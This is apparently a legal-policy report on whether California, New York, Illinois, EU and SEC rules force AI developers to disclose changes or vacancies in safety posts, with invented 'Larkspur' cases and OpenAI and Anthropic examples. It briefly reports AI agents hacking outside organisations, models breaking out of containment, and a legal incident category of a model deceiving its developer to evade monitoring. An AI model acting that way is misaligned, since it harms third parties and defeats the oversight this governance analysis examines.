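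It can be hard to tell which documents make up the legal framework. The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of its Preparedness Framework for details of who makes decisions. If that appendix is part of the legal framework, OpenAI must comply with it and publish any material changes. If not, OpenAI could rewrite the powers of its Safety Advisory Group without either duty applying. The appendix seems to be part of the legal framework, because it is an organisational protocol and readers can't understand OpenAI's decision-making without it. The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's promise to maintain the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, since Anthropic addresses California's definitions in separate documents.

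### Does the change alter the text?

The 30-day publication duty in section 22757.12(b)(2) applies when a developer modifies its framework. Because the act defines a framework as documented protocols, the natural reading is that a modification is a change to what the document says. If staff stop following the document, the developer has failed to comply with its framework, which is a different violation. On that reading, the developer does not have to publish anything under this provision when a personnel change leaves every sentence of the framework true.

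### Is the alteration material?

California's act does not define "material modification" of a framework. Its definition of a frontier model also uses "material modifications", but there the phrase refers to changes to the model.

Section 22757.12(a)(6) requires developers to describe how they revisit and update their frameworks, including "any criteria that trigger updates". The act does not require a developer to list a change of responsible officer as one of these criteria, but a developer could choose to do so and would then have to follow its own rule.

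Without such a rule, a court might borrow from securities law, where a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The investor's equivalent would be a reader who relies on the framework to judge how the developer handles risk. That reader would care if a different post gained the power to stop a release, but probably not if the title "Head of Safety" became "Vice President of Safety".

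A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. The justification does not have to explain why anyone left. Under (b)(1), the developer must also review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a minor error could stay in the text for a year or longer.

### Four invented cases

Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer from earlier, is a large frontier developer. Ines, the Model Risk Officer who approves its releases and reports to its board, leaves on 1 March.

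If the framework names Ines, Larkspur will have to change the text when Tom replaces her. Larkspur could argue that the change isn't material because the tests, thresholds and duties are the same. A critic could reply that the officer can veto a release, and that Larkspur must have thought readers would want to know who had that power. Larkspur probably has the better argument if Tom is a comparable replacement, because a framework is a set of protocols and his appointment doesn't alter them. If the critic is right and Larkspur changes the name on 1 March, it must publish the new version by 31 March. In either case, it would be unwise to leave Ines's name on the website for long, because section 22757.12(e) bans materially false or misleading statements about how a large frontier developer is implementing its framework.

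If the framework refers only to "the Model Risk Officer", it stays accurate after Tom takes over, so Larkspur never has to publish anything about the change and the disclosure lag could last indefinitely. SB 53 therefore gives developers a mild incentive to leave names out, since a company that prints a name has to keep it up to date.

The act is most useful if Larkspur abolishes the post. If the product chief then took over approvals and the reports to the board stopped, Larkspur would have removed an independent check on releases. That is very likely a material modification, so Larkspur would have to publish the revised framework and justify the change. The public would learn that the post was gone, but not necessarily when Ines left or why.

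Even then, the published text could be out of date for up to 30 days. Larkspur could adopt the new text on 1 March, release a model on 15 March with only the product chief's approval, and publish the text on 31 March. It would have met the deadline, but for two weeks the public would have believed that a risk officer had approved the model. Larkspur could argue that it was following the framework in force inside the company, while the Attorney General could argue that the published version was binding until Larkspur replaced it. The act doesn't clearly settle this. If Larkspur never revises the text, the release is a failure to comply.

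In the fourth case, the framework requires Larkspur to keep the post filled, but nobody replaces Ines. The framework's text hasn't changed, so there is no 30-day deadline. The question is whether Larkspur is complying with its own framework, as section 22757.12(a) requires. If the framework sets no time limit, a few weeks of recruitment would probably be acceptable. A release without the officer's approval would be a much clearer breach.

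The vacancy could also lead Larkspur to make a misleading statement. When a large frontier developer releases a new frontier model, section 22757.12(c) requires it to summarise the steps it took to fulfil its framework for that model. If Larkspur wrote that the model had gone through its usual approval process when there was no officer to approve it, the company could violate section 22757.12(e). The act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but this doesn't excuse the failure to comply.

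| Case | Does the text change? | Must the developer publish? | What would the public learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named officer is replaced | Yes | Only if the change is material, which is doubtful | The new name, once the developer updates the text |
| The unnamed holder of a titled post leaves | No | No | Nothing |
| The post is abolished | Yes, once the developer revises it | Very likely, within 30 days of the revision | That the post has gone, and the developer's justification |
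| A required post stays empty | No | No, but the developer may be breaking its own framework | Possibly nothing, unless the state sues |

### How the known cases fare

Five of the twelve changes at OpenAI in the earlier table, including Candela's move, happened before SB 53 took effect. Most of the later ones resemble Larkspur's second case. For example, Sandhini Agarwal's departure in July 2026 didn't make any statement in OpenAI's documents false, because they refer to the chair of the Safety Advisory Group without naming anyone. The result would be the same if Anthropic replaced Jared Kaplan as Responsible Scaling Officer.

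OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation is harder to judge, because the company may have abolished the post of Head of Safety Systems. If it did, the Frontier Governance Framework's list of officers who may propose updates became wrong, but losing one of several such officers is probably not a material change.

Section 22757.12(e) also prohibits false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whether or not they appear in a framework. OpenAI arguably made a statement about its management of catastrophic risk in August 2026, when it denied that it had disbanded its Preparedness team. The public evidence does not show that the denial was false. A company doesn't have to answer when someone asks who holds a safety post, but a materially false answer could break the law.

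### Penalties, and why a departure is not an incident

A large frontier developer that violates SB 53 faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only California's Attorney General can sue to recover it. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act doesn't specify how to count violations when a vacancy lasts through several releases, so the total could be larger if each release counts separately.

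Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury requires a report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act defines four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury
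- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A departure is not a reportable incident, even if an entire safety team resigns on the same day. If an unfilled post contributed to a reportable incident, the developer would have to report the incident but not who was in charge. The report would also be exempt from California's public-records law. The public will get only an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027.

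### What the whistleblower provisions protect

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Many people in safety posts would qualify, but outside trustees and board members probably would not, because they are not employees.

A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop these employees from making certain disclosures, or retaliate against them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If Larkspur released a model without its required officer's approval, a covered employee could report this to the Attorney General as a violation. Disclosing only that Tom had replaced Ines would not qualify for this protection.

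The employee can disclose this information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The provision does not cover disclosure to journalists, the public or outside safety organisations, so it would not protect an employee who leaked a memo to a newspaper. Leaks have been one of the main ways these changes became public. California's general whistleblower law still applies.

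Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows in court that protected activity contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. These protections are substantial, but they help information reach the state more than the public, and employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests.

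### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they bring the act into line with California's law.

New York's framework rules are nearly identical to California's. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) contains the same clause on internal governance practices, the same undefined "material modification" and the same 30-day deadline. Unlike California's rules, it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which might make it harder to write only that "senior leadership" decides. Otherwise, Larkspur's four cases would have much the same results as in California.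 The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The original act required a developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance", according to the old text preserved in Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that requires no such designation. Counsel Stack's copy gives an effective date of 19 March, eight days before Hochul signed the repeal, so the duty may have been law for about a week.

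Under the old duty, the public would not necessarily have learned who held a post. A developer could have designated a title rather than a named person, and the old definitions allowed it to redact its protocol to protect employees' privacy. But every large developer would have needed a responsible senior post, and if it had abolished its only one without a substitute, its protocol would have been incomplete.

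The amended act does require developers to give the state some names. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with an office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement must give the names and contact details of three points of contact, as well as the company's addresses and main owners. The first contact is responsible for receiving official inquiries about the act.

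The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or there is a "material change" to the information. A new first contact would probably count as a material change, since the state would otherwise send its questions to someone who had left. A developer that fails to file or to correct false information can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. New York had opened registration by November 2026, according to The Paypers, a trade publication.

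The contacts don't have to hold safety posts. A developer could list three lawyers and then replace its entire safety leadership without affecting the statement. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, but without their contacts' details. A public-records request might reveal the contacts' names, because the act exempts incident reports and assessments of internal risks from the state's public-records law, but not disclosure statements. The department might still withhold the names on privacy grounds.

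New York's law also lets the office decide what else developers must put in the statement. The office can consider further reporting or publication requirements too (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026). It could arguably use these powers to ask who holds each safety post, without waiting for another law.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois comes closest to requiring outside scrutiny of who is in charge of AI safety. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The disclosure and whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

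The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to assess a developer's internal controls in detail, including the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation. This wording seems to cover both whether someone holds the job and whether that person has enough authority to do it. An auditor who found Larkspur's post empty, or its officer unable to stop a release, would have good reason to report it.

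The act does not separately require developers to designate a responsible senior person. If a developer had none, the auditor could criticise the arrangement, but the Attorney General would still need to show that the developer had violated another duty, such as a promise in its framework. The auditor's report must list the people involved in the audit and include the lead auditor's signature, but it does not have to name the company's officers, so readers may not learn who approves its models.

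The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Because the audits are annual, a vacancy could last for months before an auditor saw it, and a short one might never appear in a report. The audits are better for checking whether a post has real authority than for learning promptly that its holder has left.

An early print of the original RAISE bill in the New York State Senate included an audit clause in almost the same words, but the law as amended in March 2026 does not require an audit. *S. 10373* (2026), introduced in the State Senate that May, would add a yearly outside check on whether developers comply with their frameworks. The bill does not mention senior personnel, but a verifier could report that a required position was vacant.

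Illinois also requires a disclosure statement with three contacts, but developers must renew it every year instead of every two. Its whistleblower provisions protect the same kind of employee as California's, and also cover reports to the state's emergency management agency.

### Enforcement, guidance and federal law

The current New York and Illinois duties have not yet taken effect, so neither state can enforce them. California's Attorney General has been able to sue under SB 53 since January 2026. A lawsuit over a vacant or abolished post could let a court decide what "material modification" means.

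Official guidance on that phrase may be slow to arrive, because SB 53 doesn't require any agency to provide it. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the act's definitions, but only those of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions affect which companies the law covers, not which changes they must publish.

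Federal law could override these state laws. SB 53, for example, does not apply where federal law preempts it. When Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had so far been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported.

Illinois also lets developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's act, if its emergency management agency designates one as suitable. The federal standard must require independent audits substantially equivalent to the state's, but the Illinois provision describes these as audits of risk assessments and incident reporting, and doesn't mention senior personnel. Developers that follow a federal standard might therefore avoid the part of the audit most likely to reveal an empty safety post.

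## Whether the EU general-purpose AI code requires disclosure

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require developers to name who holds their safety roles or to announce departures. Developers that sign it promise to define who is responsible for managing the most serious risks from their models, and to describe this in a framework they show to the European Commission. A developer that abolishes a safety role or merges it with another probably has to revise that framework. The revision goes to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of these models, but the public may see only a summary.

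### A voluntary code and a binding law

The code is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 55 of the act applies to providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model is advanced enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article does not specify which roles within a company should be responsible for this work.

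The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. The code's Safety and Security chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

Signing the code is voluntary, but it has a practical benefit. The European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code, while other companies have to prove their compliance in some other way. Signing doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid a fine. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the official text of the chapter, states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the act. The Commission also considers that the code creates no obligations beyond those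 in the act. A signatory that breaks a promise in the code has therefore not necessarily broken the law, but it has weakened its main evidence of compliance.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Some of the 21 probably have no model advanced enough to need that chapter. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, such companies may choose to apply it to their less advanced models.

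TechInformed reported that Meta refused to sign any part of the code, which it considered too restrictive, and that the first list of signatories included no Chinese developers. These companies must still comply with the act if they offer their models in the EU, but they have not promised to follow the code's rules on responsibilities and framework updates. For example, if Meta took the power to approve models away from its Chief AI Officer, the code would not require it to tell the AI Office.

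### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this extension does little to help developers that release a new model every few months.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can demand information, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

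The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed the first use of the powers but did not say which companies had received the requests.

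In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked into outside organisations over the summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. By 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, and Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

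None of the questions the European Commission has described concerns who holds which post. It asked the two companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and how they had changed their safety practices as a result, according to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A full answer about changed practices might mention a reorganisation of safety staff, but a company could reasonably describe only technical measures.

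Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the act doesn't cover testing before release because it exempts research. That argument could decide the hacking cases, but it matters less for safety roles. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, and they need people to manage the risks of those models even if the act doesn't cover their tests of unreleased ones.

### Responsibilities for posts and levels

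Measure 8.1 of the code requires signatories to "clearly define responsibilities" for managing systemic risk at all levels of the organisation. It lists four responsibilities:

- **Oversight** is supervision of the company's processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk.
- **Ownership** is the job of managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring** covers helping with the processes and checking how they work.
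- **Assurance** means giving the board, or a suitable independent body, grounds for confidence that the processes are adequate.

The code's glossary treats a list that follows "including" or "includes" as a minimum, so a developer can't leave out any of these responsibilities. But it may divide them among its board, executives, operational teams and any internal or external auditors in whatever way suits its structure.

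Measure 8.1 does not require developers to name the people who hold safety roles. If Larkspur, the invented developer, makes its Model Risk Officer responsible for monitoring, it has defined the responsibility clearly whether Ines or Tom holds the job. An empty post is harder to reconcile with the code. Under Measure 8.2, a developer's management must oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to everyone with an assigned responsibility, and the first resource listed is people. A vacancy of a few weeks during recruitment would hardly matter, but a developer that left its only monitoring post empty for ten months would have trouble arguing that it had provided enough staff.

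Measure 1.1 requires the framework to describe how the developer has allocated these responsibilities, but the code doesn't specify how detailed that description must be. The code requires only a "high-level description" of the developer's risk processes in general, but doesn't use that phrase for the allocation of responsibilities. The AI Office could therefore argue that "senior leadership decides" is too vague. Even if it took that view, a list of job titles would be enough.

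### When a change requires an update

Measure 1.3 requires signatories to update the framework "as appropriate" to keep the required information current, including the allocation of responsibilities. A personnel change therefore calls for an update only if it makes the description of those responsibilities inaccurate. When Tom replaces Ines as Model Risk Officer, "the Model Risk Officer monitors systemic risk" remains true, and Larkspur has nothing to update. If Larkspur abolishes the post and divides its duties among the product chief and two team leaders, the description is wrong and Larkspur should correct it.

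The EU code is somewhat stricter about framework changes than California's SB 53, which requires publication only if a modification is material. A developer could argue over the code's words "as appropriate", but would struggle to defend a framework that gives a central responsibility to a post that no longer exists. Each update must also include a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. If a company abolished a post, the AI Office would receive the company's reason for the new arrangement, though not necessarily the reason the last holder left.

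Vacancies are less likely to lead to an update, because the description can remain accurate while nobody does the job. They might come up in a framework assessment, which a signatory must carry out at least every 12 months after it puts a model on the market. The assessment covers whether the framework is adequate and whether the signatory has followed it, including any failures and the reasons. A signatory must carry out an assessment sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its own adherence to it, has been materially undermined. The code's examples include serious incidents and safeguards that have become less effective. None concerns staff, but the list is not exhaustive, so the long absence of the person who monitors risk could qualify.

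The AI Office would have to ask for that assessment, because Measure 1.4 requires signatories to give the office unredacted access to the framework and to updates but does not mention assessments.

### When the AI Office finds out

The five-business-day deadline in Measure 1.4 starts only when the framework or update is "confirmed". The glossary defines this as having received the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. The code does not set a fixed number of days between a reorganisation and those approvals.

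Suppose Larkspur abolishes Ines's post on Monday 1 March. Its lawyers redraft the framework, two committees comment on it, and the board approves the new text on Monday 10 May. Larkspur then has until Monday 17 May to give the AI Office access to it. Larkspur could meet this five-day deadline and still inform the AI Office 77 days after abolishing the post. The AI Office could object that Larkspur should have updated the framework sooner, but it would have to rely on the vaguer duty to keep the information current.

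The AI Office could learn of a change earlier if the company released a model. Signatories must provide a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market, although the AI Office may accept an interim version first. The report must describe how the company decided to proceed. If Larkspur released a model in April with approval from its product chief instead of its risk officer, an accurate report would probably make that clear. Signatories must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

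A resignation would not trigger the code's rules on serious incidents, which cover events such as deaths, major cyberattacks and disruption of critical infrastructure, with reporting deadlines from two to 15 days. If an unfilled post contributed to such an incident, the company would have to report the chain of events that led to the incident. It might mention the post, depending on how far back it traced the causes.

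The company does not have to volunteer a name in any of these cases. The AI Office can use its information-gathering powers to ask for one, and signatories must keep records of key risk-management decisions in case the office asks for them. But the regulator and the public might both be unaware of an ordinary handover from one person to another.

### What reaches the public

Measure 10.2, which covers publication, is much weaker. Signatories must publish a summarised version of their framework and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. A company doesn't have to publish its framework at all if its models are all at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The measure sets no deadline for publication.

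It is debatable whether assessing or reducing risk requires the public to know about a safety post. One argument for publication is that outside researchers can't judge whether a company's safeguards will hold if they don't know who has the power to enforce them. A company could answer that the AI Office can make that judgement from the full text, and that the risk is the same whether or not the public sees an organisation chart. The company's reading fits the wording more easily, especially for a change in who holds a post. The case for publication is stronger when a company abolishes an independent check on releases, because that affects how far anyone should trust the rest of the summary.

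The AI Office generally can't disclose what it receives. Article 78 of the act protects confidential information, and the code applies that article to whatever signatories send the office. The rules for fining proceedings, in force since 10 August 2026, also protect confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. EU residents can request documents from the Commission under its general access rules, but these exempt commercial interests and investigations, so a request for a company's unredacted framework would probably fail, at least in part.

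Employees can report possible violations to the regulator through a whistleblower tool, which *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes as secure. Someone at Larkspur who knew that a required post was empty could use it, and the office would treat the report as confidential. Outsiders have a separate complaint tool, but the Commission says it is for infringements by providers of AI systems, which are the products built on models. It is unclear whether an outside tracker could use it to report a vacancy at a model developer.

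California's law requires the largest developers to publish a framework, which narrows the gap between what the regulator and the public see. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for both California and EU law, so it would probably also post any revision made for the EU on its website. The copy it gives the AI Office may be more detailed than the public one.

Most of the known personnel changes would not have required a framework update even if the code had applied in full. As under SB 53, a framework that lists only job titles stays accurate when the person holding a title changes. Examples include Sandhini Agarwal's departure from OpenAI and Peter DeSantis's takeover of Rohit Prasad's group at Amazon. OpenAI's merger of research and safety in July 2026 is a harder case because it changed how the roles relate to each other.

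### OpenAI's merger and the monitoring role

Measure 8.1 sets a general duty to define responsibilities and describes one arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be good enough. To qualify for this presumption, a large company must meet a condition for each of the four responsibilities.

| Responsibility | Condition for the presumption | What is publicly known about OpenAI since July 2026 |
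|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or suitable independent body has the responsibility | The board has a Safety and Security Committee, and the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary have oversight for EU purposes |
| Ownership | Executives who also run activities such as research or product development have it | Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, would fit, but no public source confirms that she has it |
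| Support and monitoring | At least one member of executive management has it, and does not also run research or product development | Holder not established |
| Assurance | A suitable person or body, such as a head of internal audit, has it, with support from an audit function | Holder not established |

The conditions resemble a common arrangement in banks, where the people who take risks have to manage them, a separate function checks their work, and auditors check both. The merger fits the ownership condition well, because that condition makes the people who run research responsible for risk, which is consistent with the case that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made for the merger. The critics' worry about independence relates more to the monitoring condition, which requires at least one executive whose job does not depend on finishing models.

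The merger would therefore fit the presumption if OpenAI had a separate executive to monitor the risks, but no public document identifies one. The decision-making appendix of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentions a "safety organization leader" but doesn't use the code's four categories.

If Glaese has the monitoring role, OpenAI very probably fails the condition, because she also leads research. OpenAI might answer that her research concerns alignment, which aims to make models safer and doesn't itself produce systemic risk. That answer would be hard to reconcile with Chen's account of the merger, since he wanted to integrate safety work more closely with the development of new models.

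Saachi Jain, whom OpenAI calls its head of safety, is a more promising candidate. Jain has no publicly known responsibility for research or products. Read literally, the condition covers only the monitor's own responsibilities, so Jain could qualify despite reporting to Glaese. But signatories are supposed to interpret the code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and the code lists "sufficient independence" for staff who assess risk among the signs of a healthy risk culture. An AI Office official could reasonably doubt the independence of a monitor who reports to a head of research.

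Jain may also be too junior to be the monitor, who must belong to the "management body in its executive function". The glossary defines this as a corporate organ that sets the company's strategy and manages it from day to day. Someone at least two levels below the chief executive may not belong to it. The code's examples of a suitable monitor are a chief risk officer and a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework", so the drafters apparently meant to include more than the few people at the very top. But Jain ranks below a vice president, according to the known reporting lines.

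OpenAI may also have given the role to someone outside the merged organisation, such as its general counsel or chief information security officer, neither of whom would normally run research. In that case, the merger would not have directly affected the monitoring condition. However, the code makes risk assessments part of the monitoring role, and the leaders of OpenAI's research on specific risks report to Jain, and so ultimately to Glaese. A general counsel who relied on their findings would meet the wording of the condition more fully than its purpose.

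The relevant management body may even be in Ireland. The code defines such a body by reference to national law, and OpenAI has made its Irish company responsible for compliance. If a director there is formally assigned to monitor systemic risk, reorganising research staff in the United States might not change that assignment.

Public evidence isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI meets the condition, but the merger made one simple way of meeting it less plausible. A senior head of safety outside the research organisation would have been an obvious monitor, but OpenAI's safety teams now report to an executive who also runs research.

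If OpenAI failed the condition, it would lose the presumption but would not automatically breach the code. It would then have to convince the AI Office that its own arrangement defines the responsibilities clearly and suits its structure. If it could not, it would have broken a promise in a voluntary code. To fine OpenAI over the arrangement, the Commission would have to find a violation of the act, most likely of the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The merger took place before the Commission's powers began, but this gives OpenAI little protection because the duties already applied and the new structure was still in place in August.

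The merger may not have required OpenAI to change its framework, since "safety organization leader" could still describe Jain or Glaese. But if OpenAI had assigned monitoring to the head of safety systems in a fuller version for the AI Office, and then reassigned that duty, it would have needed to update that version.

Anthropic may not meet the same condition, since Jared Kaplan was also its chief science officer when he became Responsible Scaling Officer. He took that role before the code existed, and Anthropic may have assigned monitoring to someone else for EU purposes. But if the Responsible Scaling Officer is the monitor and Kaplan still has both jobs, Anthropic would have difficulty claiming the presumption.

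The AI Office could resolve both cases by asking each company who monitors systemic risk and what else that person runs, but it may have more urgent work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the policy organisation Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk reports that in November 2026 Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. The groups' examples were computing power and test results, which are much harder to verify than an executive's name.

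## What stock-market rules and agreements with authorities add

US stock-market rules require a listed company to report within days when a director or one of a few top officers leaves. Heads of AI safety are rarely among those officers. Anthropic has had to follow these rules since November 2026, but it could still replace its Responsible Scaling Officer without filing a report. OpenAI is not yet listed. Its 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California protect its board safety committee, but any notice of changes goes to officials, not the public. Six companies have promised under a White House accord to form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, but they do not have to say who leads them.

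### The four-day rule

Companies whose shares trade on a US exchange must file a Form 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, when certain events happen between their regular reports. Item 5.02 of the form deals with directors and top officers, and a company normally has four business days to report a change. Weil's *Form 8-K Triggering Events* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the offices:

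| Person | Must the company report a departure? | Must it report an appointment? |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Yes | Yes, unless shareholders elected the director at a meeting |
| Chief executive, president, chief financial officer, chief accounting officer, chief operating officer, or anyone doing a similar job | Yes | Yes |
| Any other "named executive officer" | Yes | No |
| Anyone else, including most heads of safety | No | No |

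A named executive officer is an executive whose pay the company must publish. At most large companies, these are the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other highest-paid executive officers. An AI company's chief scientist could easily qualify. The company would then have to report that the scientist was leaving, but not who was taking over.

The four days run from the day a person gives notice, if that comes before the departure. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, is listed, and its finance chief tells the board on Monday 1 March that she will leave on 30 June. Larkspur must report this by Friday 5 March, almost four months before she leaves. If Ines, its Model Risk Officer, leaves without notice on the same Monday, Larkspur does not have to report it.

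Appointments can take longer to appear. WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024), another law firm's guide, notes that a company may in limited circumstances delay reporting a new officer. The usual reason is that the company plans to announce the appointment itself.

The list doesn't include the title of head of safety, and the job has little in common with running a company's finances or operations. Pay is the only other way onto the list, and only executive officers can qualify that way. The SEC defines these as the president, vice presidents in charge of a principal unit or function, and others who make policy for the company. Someone who reports to a vice president of research, as Saachi Jain does at OpenAI, probably doesn't qualify, and neither does a researcher who makes no company policy, no matter how much they are paid.

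If OpenAI had been a listed company throughout, it probably would not have had to file a Form 8-K for any of the twelve changes in the earlier table. Most involved staff who, as far as is known, were not executive officers. Sam Altman left the board's safety committee but stayed on the board, and Item 5.02 of the form does not require a filing when a director leaves only a committee. Paul Christiano joined the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which would not be the listed company.

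### The list of names in prospectuses and annual reports

A second rule, Item 401 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, requires companies to name their directors and executive officers in a prospectus and then every year. The rule's 1997 edition in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Directors, executive officers, promoters and control persons*, already required companies to "indicate all positions and offices" that each director held. Olshan's *Practice Pointers for Better Disclosure of Director and Executive Officer Professional Biographies* describes the same duty for executive officers, including the periods they served.

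The words "all positions" could matter a great deal for safety posts that senior people hold alongside their main job. If a company's chief science officer is an executive officer and also approves model releases under the safety framework, the company arguably has to list both roles. It could argue that the second is a set of duties, not a position, but that would be awkward for Anthropic, whose policy promises to "maintain the position" of Responsible Scaling Officer.

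Even a complete annual list can miss people. According to SEC staff guidance, the annual report should cover current officers rather than everyone who served during the past financial year. An interim officer who served from April to October would never appear on the list.

Item 401 also covers "significant employees" who are not executive officers, such as research scientists, if they make or are expected to make a significant contribution to the business. This looks like the rule most likely to cover a head of safety. A head of safety who can delay a major release should meet this test, because such a person affects the business as much as most sales managers do. But a company could argue that its head of safety protects the public and contributes little to sales. In practice the company decides, and outsiders would struggle to show that it chose wrongly.

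The clause also exempts companies that already file regular reports with the SEC. It therefore applies mainly to a company's first registration statement. If a company named its head of safety there, the clause would not require it to name the successor a year later.

Directors and senior policy-making officers of a listed company must also report their share ownership on a Form 3 within 10 days of taking up their posts, and the form has a space for the officer's title. A tracker can search these forms by company for free to find new executive officers whose appointments did not require a Form 8-K, although a person with two roles might enter only the better-known one.

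### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic's registration statement took effect on 18 November 2026, and the company expected trading to begin on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). It raised $81.3 billion in its debut (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

The statement, known as an S-1, went through several versions. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, noted that an amendment in early November contained new text on AI safety. The third amendment, filed on 17 November, identifies Dario Amodei on its cover as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board. It is not established whether this amendment names the Responsible Scaling Officer. The name would be in the "Management" section, where a company normally puts the names and careers that Item 401 requires.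 If Jared Kaplan, the last publicly known holder, is listed there as chief science officer, his entry should also show whether he is still Responsible Scaling Officer. Leaving the post out would be only weak evidence that he had given it up, since Anthropic may not think it has to list the post.

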